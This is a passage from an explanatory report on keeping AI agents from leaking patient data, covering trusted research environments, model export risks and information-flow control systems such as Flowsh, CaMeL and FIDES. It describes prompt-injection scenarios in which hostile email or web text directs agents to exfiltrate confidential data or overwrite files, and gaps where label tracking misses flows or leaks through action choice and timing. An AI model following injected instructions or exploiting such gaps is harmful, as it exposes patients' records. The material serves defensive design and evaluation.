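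The case of UK Biobank, which holds genetic, lifestyle and health information on 500,000 people, shows what can happen without this review. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) says someone removed de-identified participant data from its research platform and listed it for sale on a consumer website. According to bne IntelliNews' *UK Biobank data breach sees participant research data listed* (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive blamed three academic institutions that had approved access. The platform had controls on people, projects and settings, but HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* says its output controls lagged behind best practice. Most secure environments for health data hold results in an "airlock" until someone has checked them. UK Biobank's list of actions includes ending downloads of individual participants' data and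 introducing a manual airlock, followed by an automated one.

### Models entering and leaving

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) runs a TRE that links volunteers in long-running population studies to their health and other records. Under its policy of 21 May 2026, researchers may use AI methods inside the TRE if their project has approval, but they must not bring in pre-trained or partly trained models "under any circumstances." They also can't take any model out.

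The import ban effectively keeps agents out of the TRE. Researchers cannot reach a cloud model from inside the isolated environment, and the ban stops them from bringing in a downloaded one. They could still train a small model from scratch on the study data, but this would not produce a useful language model.

The policy has become stricter. In December 2025, UK LLC let researchers apply to import a model but banned exports. It also warned that a general-purpose model can predict many medical outcomes besides the one a project has approval to study. In the May version, UK LLC cites public concern about data security, disclosure and biased results, and says it will probably allow more as it understands the risks better. Imported model files can also be a security risk because some formats can run code when opened.

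The export ban has a firmer technical basis. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to fit the data. If the data cover few patients in great detail, the weights can store details of particular patients instead of general patterns. A reviewer can't detect this by reading the weights. A model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, enough space for 28 million records of 1,000 bytes.

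TREs can instead test a trained model with SACRO-ML, a software tool that checks for signs that the model reveals who or what was in its training data. One test is for membership inference, in which an attacker uses the model's confidence in its predictions to guess whether a particular patient was in the training data. Suppose the tester has 100 patients, half of them from the training data. Random guessing would sort about 50 correctly. If the tester can sort 80 correctly using the model's confidence, the model is revealing who was in the training data. If the model was trained only on people with one disease, knowing that someone was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

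In a pilot called VISTA, Clarke and colleagues tried SACRO-ML in the secure data environment for Eastern England. They concluded that its checks can fit into real research without disrupting analysis, but that users need clearer guidance. A pass shows only that the attacks it tried failed. A stronger attack might still succeed, so a pass supports a decision to release a model but can't guarantee that the model is safe.

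Hotchkiss and colleagues suggest avoiding most exports by having the trusted research environment (TRE) host the finished model and let outsiders send it questions. The weights then stay inside, but someone could still use the questions to test whether a particular person's data was used in training, so the TRE has to limit and log them. The public seems to prefer containment. At a workshop the group held, 82% of participants were happy for researchers to train AI on their data inside a TRE, and 12% outside one.

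### Trials of agents close to patient data

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put a language-model agent inside a TRE and measured how well it worked, though several projects have tested parts of the idea.

*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* comes closest to this setting. Researchers used GPT-4 from inside Imperial College Healthcare's secure data environment, over a private network connection to Microsoft's cloud. The records had no names or dates. GPT-4 followed a fixed sequence of prompts rather than choosing its own actions, so it wasn't an agent.

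*RESCUE* uses four agents, built on OpenAI's Codex, to search a children's hospital's data warehouse for patients who may have a rare disease. The developers switched off web browsing and sent all model requests to a private Microsoft endpoint. However, this is a hospital system and lacks a TRE's review of each result.

In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether models small enough to run inside a TRE are good enough to be useful. They gave agents 20 tasks from a British study that has followed young people since they were 14. The agents had to write and run programs that turned raw survey answers into 102 clean variables, which the researchers compared with experts' work. The tests ran on University College London's computers.

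The best model, Gemma 4 31B, fully completed 75% of the tasks. The researchers' guest article for DARE UK says the strongest models succeeded "up to 87.9% of the time," but that figure is the average share of variables they got right in each task. Gemma can run on a single high-end consumer graphics card, so hardware needn't prevent TREs from using it. *Understanding the TRE landscape* (DARE UK, 2025) reports that 70% of British TREs now offer graphics processors or other AI computing, up from under half in 2023.

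Weaker models made mistakes that are hard to see. Ministral 3 14B mislabelled some missing incomes, and its program ran without a warning. In the analysis that followed, being in paid work at 19 predicted an income £10.60 higher at age 32 instead of £38.64 lower. An output check wouldn't catch this because it only looks for patients who might be identifiable, so a researcher still has to review the agent's code.

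Andy Boyd, one of the paper's authors, works at UK LLC, whose policy currently bans the models the paper recommends. The policy and the recommendation are compatible if UK LLC later installs and vets a model itself, instead of researchers each bringing in their own.

### Keeping the model away from the records

*ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a cloud model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but never receives patient data. It helps NHS staff in Nottinghamshire find groups of patients, such as people with type 2 diabetes who take semaglutide.

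The agent looks up the right terms in a catalogue of 16,452 medical concepts and writes a logical query, such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide." The surrounding software turns the query into database code and runs it behind a firewall. The agent gets back no count, only a link that the user can open on the NHS's own network, so differencing through the agent is impossible. The user's question does reach the model, so staff mustn't type a patient's name in it.

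In a trial that ran for more than seven months, 128 staff from 15 practices covering 148,319 patients held 354 chats. That is fewer than three each on average, so the trial gives little evidence about heavy use. The researchers then asked the agent 82 questions, based on real requests, in one long chat. On average, it found 76% of the patients it should have, and 85% of those it returned were correct. That may be accurate enough for a first estimate of how many people smoke in each district, but a practice that used the list to schedule medication reviews would miss about a quarter of the patients. The isolation also makes some errors harder to fix, because the agent can't see when a query has returned no patients. Users have to find mistakes by reading the logic, though it is short and in plain terms.

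*Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows* describes a similar separation that the Czech national health system uses for human researchers. Researchers write and test their database code on artificial records. Staff then run the finished code on the real records and check the results before release. Groups of fewer than ten normally have to be hidden or merged. An agent could do the researcher's part with full internet access, since it would have no real records to leak. Staff would need to read its code carefully before running it, because hostile or faulty code would have access to all the real records.

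| Arrangement | What the model reads | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Local model inside the TRE | Research records | Smaller models make more mistakes |
| Private connection to a cloud model | Research records | A cloud company processes the data |
| Cloud model that only writes queries | The question and a list of medical terms | The agent can't check its results |
| Agent that works on artificial records | Artificial records | Staff must review and run the code |

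### The European Health Data Space

The European Union is making secure environments mandatory for much of this research. The European Health Data Space Regulation, (EU) 2025/327, has been in force since 26 March 2025. Researchers who receive a permit from a public access body to reuse health records will have to work in a "secure processing environment." Only people named in the permit may enter, each under their own identity. The operator must log their activity and keep the logs for at least a year. Researchers may download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics.

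The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the technical requirements. Most of the rules on research use apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genomic and some other data from 26 March 2031.

The regulation allows data to be used to train AI, but the download rule also applies to models. A model that has memorised patients' records doesn't count as non-personal data, so the researcher can't take it out. The permits name people, so an agent would presumably have to work under a researcher's identity. The logs should then separate the agent's actions from the researcher's, or an auditor won't know which of them ran a query.

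Inoue (2026) argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that legal rules of this kind also need continuing oversight after researchers get access. The UK Biobank case supports this, because the three institutions already had approval when the data left.

### The price of strong control

A TRE removes most of what makes an agent convenient. Without the internet, the agent can't look up a paper when it finds an unexpected result, unless the operator has loaded a local copy of PubMed. New software needs approval, which slows an agent that would normally install any package it needs. DARE UK acknowledges that TREs can limit the data types, tools and computing power available to researchers.

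Release is slow as well, because a person has to read each file. A team studying potassium across three clinics can usually wait, but a physician who needs to know today whether to stop a patient's drug can't. The physician also needs information about a named patient, which output checking exists to block.

In return, the TRE controls individual records much more tightly than an allowlist can. An agent inside one that follows a hostile instruction or misreads its task has no connection through which to send the records. It could put them in a file and request an export, but a reviewer would have to approve the file first. This is a good trade-off for research that can wait, provided the operator limits how many files the agent may submit and reviewers have time to read them.

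## Flowsh: deciding what may leave by what has been read

A reviewer at a TRE can refuse a file because of its contents, but an allowlist covers only the destination. If the hospital permits PubMed, the proxy passes searches that the agent sends before it opens the patient's chart, when it has nothing to reveal, and searches that it sends afterwards, when it has read her diagnoses. If the hospital takes PubMed off the list, the proxy blocks the searches in both cases.

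Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, labels data by where it came from and uses those labels to decide where it may go. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the shell, the command line through which an agent runs programs. The paper's research prototype, Flowsh, runs each command in a sandbox, sends its traffic through a proxy that inspects it, and tracks what the command has read.

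### Labels and the basic rule

Each label lists who may read the data and marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The patient's laboratory values are trusted, and only her physician and the hospital's systems may read them. Anyone may read a PubMed abstract, but it is untrusted because outsiders wrote it. A referral letter is both restricted and untrusted.

Data with label L may go to destination D only if D is cleared for L:

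L ⊑ C(D)

C(D) is the most restrictive label that D is cleared to receive, and ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than." For the reader list, this simply means that D must be on it. An output takes the combined restrictions of its inputs:

L(output) = L(input 1) ⊔ L(input 2) ⊔ …

Combining reader lists keeps only the readers who appear on every list. If the physician and the pharmacist may read the laboratory file, but only the physician may read a psychiatric note, a summary of both may go only to the physician. The output is also untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted.

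The rule doesn't depend on the words in the summary, so a paraphrase of the chart has the same label as the chart.

### From files to programs to connections

Flowsh gives each command one label, which combines everything that could have influenced it:

L(command) = L(conversation) ⊔ L(arguments) ⊔ L(files opened) ⊔ L(sites contacted)

When the agent runs its potassium program, a monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file the program opens, including files opened by programs it starts. Opening a file counts as reading all of it. The proxy adds each site's label before any data comes back. Flowsh then attaches the final label to the program's printed output and to every file it changed.

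The labels stay with the files after the session ends. If the agent saves the potassium trend on Monday, a new conversation that opens the file on Tuesday takes on the same restrictions. File names have a separate label, which matters when staff name files after patients. Commands can't rewrite these labels. If the monitor loses track of what a command opened, Flowsh treats the command as if it may have read anything and applies the most restrictive label.

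Flowsh holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes. It applies them if the rules allow, and otherwise asks a person to accept or reject them as a group. Network requests are irreversible, so the proxy checks each one, including ordinary page fetches, before forwarding it.

A blocked request returns an error, and the command keeps running. When it finishes, the agent receives an approval number for that combination of label and destination. The agent can attach the number to its next command, and Flowsh then asks a person for approval before running it. The approval applies only to that command and doesn't restrict the wording of the request, so a physician who approves a PubMed search has not limited it to a drug name. The hospital still needs the proxy's limits on length and operation.

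### Two orders of work

Under the basic rule, the potassium question can go well or badly depending on which step comes first:

| Step | Search first | Chart first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent searches PubMed. The proxy allows it because the conversation contains nothing restricted. | The agent reads the chart. The conversation takes on the chart's restrictions. |
| 2 | The agent reads the chart. The conversation takes on the chart's restrictions. | The agent searches PubMed. The proxy blocks it because NCBI isn't on the chart's reader list. |
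| 3 | The agent answers the physician, using both. | The agent answers without the literature, or asks for approval. |

The first order works only if the physician's question doesn't identify the patient. A question that names the patient should carry her chart's restrictions from the start, so the proxy would block even the first search. The hospital could avoid this by giving physicians a separate box for the literature question.

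Searching first also requires the agent to know what to look for. The chart may show that the patient recently started trimethoprim, an antibiotic that can raise potassium, but once the agent has read the chart, it can no longer search for the drug.

The policy that Kim and colleagues tested is looser than the basic rule. It lets confidential data go anywhere as long as the agent has read nothing untrusted, on the reasoning that no attacker can then have influenced the request. An agent that had read only trusted laboratory values could put them in a PubMed search. The exception makes sense if attackers are the only concern, but it gives no protection against the oversharing that Gurung and colleagues measured. A hospital should remove it, which takes a small configuration change. Kim and colleagues warn that doing so may mean more approvals and fewer completed tasks, but they didn't measure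 the effect.

### Splitting the job between two agents

The hospital can restore some of the lost function by using two agents. A search agent receives the general question about the drug and high potassium but never sees the record. A chart agent reads the record and has no outside access. Articles can pass freely from the search agent to the chart agent, which combines them with the record and answers the physician. The search agent can't judge which articles apply to the patient, so it should collect more than the chart agent will need and let it choose.

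The chart agent and the search agent can even share a folder. If the search agent opens notes that the chart agent saved there, the label on the notes blocks any further outside searches.

The trimethoprim search needs information to move the other way, from the chart to the search agent. For such cases, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) suggests having an isolated model read the restricted text and reply only with yes or no, or with a choice from a fixed list. The policy can release these short answers while blocking free text. A hospital could prepare 16 searches on causes of high potassium and let the chart agent pick one.

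A choice among 16 carries 4 bits. Five such choices carry 20 bits, which is enough in principle to single out one person in a district of 500,000, since that takes only 19 bits (2¹⁹ = 524,288). The hospital should therefore limit the number of choices for each question.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a main agent has a helper read the restricted data. The helper may still use tools as far as its label allows, and its result comes back sealed. The main agent takes on the restrictions only when it opens the result, so it can keep searching until then.

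### How Flowsh performed

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks with simulated email, calendars and code repositories, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They ran every task three times. None involved patient records.

In 19 attack scenarios, the researchers put hostile text in an email, a web page or another source the agent had to read. The attacker's goal was to send confidential data to their own server in eight scenarios and to overwrite a protected file in the other 11. The researchers assumed that once the model had read the hostile text, the attacker chose everything the model did next.

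They ran each control with an ideal approver, who always made the right decision, and again with no approver. These are the results on the office and programming tasks:

| Control | Tasks completed with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approver | Successful attacks without approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox with allowlist | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
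| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels on the conversation only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

The attack totals differ because the researchers left out runs in which the agent never read the hostile text.

Flowsh and the standard sandbox both stopped every attempted leak. The sandbox's three failures all involved an overwritten file. The attackers' servers weren't on the sandbox's allowlist, so the experiment didn't test the leak that an allowlist handles worst, in which patient data leaves through a permitted host. Flowsh's rule is designed to cover that case, provided the label is right and the exception for trusted data is off.

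The false blocks are more worrying for a hospital. Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 24 runs that used only trusted data or only public data. It completed 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted text with confidential data, as a chart containing a referral letter would. None of these 27 runs contained an attack. In 18 of the 21 failures, Flowsh had blocked a network request or a tool call. With the ideal approver, it completed 21 of the 27 and needed about 2.5 approvals per completed task.

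On Terminal-Bench, Flowsh needed 0.4 approvals per completed task and completed 67.8% of runs, while the open sandbox needed 9.7 approvals and completed 77.5%. The researchers had labelled the task files as public, so this result is weak evidence of how Flowsh would perform on confidential records. Some of the failures occurred because Flowsh ends every background process when a command finishes. A hospital program that relies on a local database server would have the same problem.

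Each command took between 0.4 and 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the open sandbox. Whole tasks took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens. A physician would hardly notice the delay on one question about potassium, but the extra tokens would raise the cost of processing every chart.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 apply flow rules to the agent's plan and tool calls, not to the shell. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how one of them, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, works. One model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values such as a date or an address. An interpreter runs the plan, records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and checks the policy before each tool call.

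A hostile referral letter could change a value that the second model extracts, but neither the letter nor the chart could add a step to the plan. The plan may contain branches that the first model wrote in advance, so it could include a search for trimethoprim if one of those branches provided for it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the method to agents that operate a screen, again with the loops and branches written before the work starts.

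FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It stores restricted results in variables that the planning model can pass to other tools without reading them. The model can open a variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's restrictions.

This reduces the order-of-work problem. If the chart stays in a variable, the agent can fetch it first and still search for the drug named in the question, because nothing in the chart has influenced the search. A closed-off model then combines the chart with the articles. In effect, one system contains both agents from the split. Costa and colleagues didn't test this use, since their experiment hid untrusted data in variables but not confidential data.

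FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In these tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without enforced rules, while none succeeded against FIDES with rules enforced. Using GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks in each of the four areas, compared with 70% to 99% for the ordinary agent without rules. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so some of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables.

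Later work has reduced the need for human help. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) told the model which rules applied and had it justify opening a variable. With o3-mini, their agent completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human involvement, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many interventions as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

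In a later, less encouraging test, Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. Its rules blocked at least 17 of the others, even though they were harmless. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger model might fix those failures.

Both systems depend on tools with known effects, such as "send an email." A shell command can start other programs, so its text may not reveal what it will read or send. Flowsh therefore watches the command as it runs. The two approaches can be combined, as in Kim and colleagues' tests, where the agent used variables and a closed-off model alongside Flowsh.

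Web pages raise a similar difficulty because one page can mix a hospital's own text with a patient's message. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets the site's owner label each part of the page separately. Across five models, its browser agent completed 67.1–86.1% of harmless tasks on 28 mock websites and blocked every attack. It needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. A hospital could label its own patient portal this way, but someone would have to keep the labels correct as the pages change.

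### Where the rules become too strict or too loose

Labels can spread until nobody may receive the result. For example, a patient might have three files. The kidney and heart teams may read the first, the heart team and the pharmacy the second, and the pharmacy and the kidney team the third. No team may read all three, so a summary of them can't go to any team. Flowsh always keeps the user on the list of permitted readers, so a physician using the agent could read the summary but not share it.

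*APPA* (2026) formally proves that labels under such rules can only tighten as an agent reads more. In simulations, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that a system's size and how its tools are divided among agents strongly affect how far labels spread. Good design, such as the split between search and chart, reduces this spread but can't eliminate it, so someone eventually has to loosen a label. *APPA* lets the operator register particular transformations whose output gets a looser label. A hospital might register a program that reduces a medication list to drug classes, but if the program lets a name through, the system will treat the name as safe to release.

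A model's summary makes this harder because nobody can tell exactly which sources shaped it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the choice of which parts of a model's input to label separately as an unsolved problem. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied put trusted and untrusted text into the same conversation. It is safest to give the summary the restrictions of every source the model read, even if one contributed nothing.

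Software can try to estimate which sources mattered. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way with one small model, Qwen3-8B, but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. For patient records, the misses outweigh the benefit because a single one can disclose a diagnosis. A second tracker, NeuroTaint, missed 13 of 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms in 200 harmless cases when its own developers tested it in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026). FIDES missed 92 and raised 106 in the same test. Many of FIDES's misses involved data that passed between sessions or came from sources without labels, so a hospital has to label stored files and tool results before it can rely on any such system.

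Approvals could also become routine, as they did for Claude Code's users. Flowsh requests approval less often, and in 39 of 45 attack runs its first request concerned the attack, so the approver had not clicked through harmless requests beforehand. But 200 questions a day that mix untrusted text with confidential data would produce about 500 requests, at 2.5 per question. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether the information Flowsh provides helps real people decide what to approve.

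Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of approval requests by asking the user to vouch for a document once, rather than approve each action based on it. An email with ten tasks then needs one request instead of ten. Vouching for a referral letter makes it trusted, but doesn't permit the chart to leave. They deliberately left out a similar blanket release for confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

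A model could make some of these decisions. FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), has an isolated model compare an outgoing message with the diagnosis records the agent has seen. In one example, it blocked a note that revealed a client's diagnoses, and the agent then wrote a vaguer one. The same check could allow a plain search for trimethoprim after the agent has read the chart. But it could miss a combination of ordinary details that identifies the patient.

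Like its choice of web page, the agent's choice of action can reveal data. If the agent looks up low-potassium diets only for patients with high potassium results, the lookup discloses the result. Costa and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover leaks through such choices or through the timing of requests. They considered a stronger rule too restrictive because it would in effect bar the agent from any publicly visible action after it had read anything confidential. The basic rule comes close to doing this to a single agent that has opened the chart, but a split or an approval makes such leaks possible again.

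The hospital can prevent this leak for the potassium question by running all 16 prepared searches every time, before anyone opens the chart. This takes less than six seconds at NCBI's limit of three requests per second. The chart agent can then pick the relevant articles without anyone outside the hospital learning which ones it used.

Flowsh also labels whole sites, so it can't tell one account from another on the same host. The same gap let Cowork upload files to a stranger's account. Kim and colleagues suggest considering account credentials in a later version. Until then, the hospital needs a separate rule for accounts.
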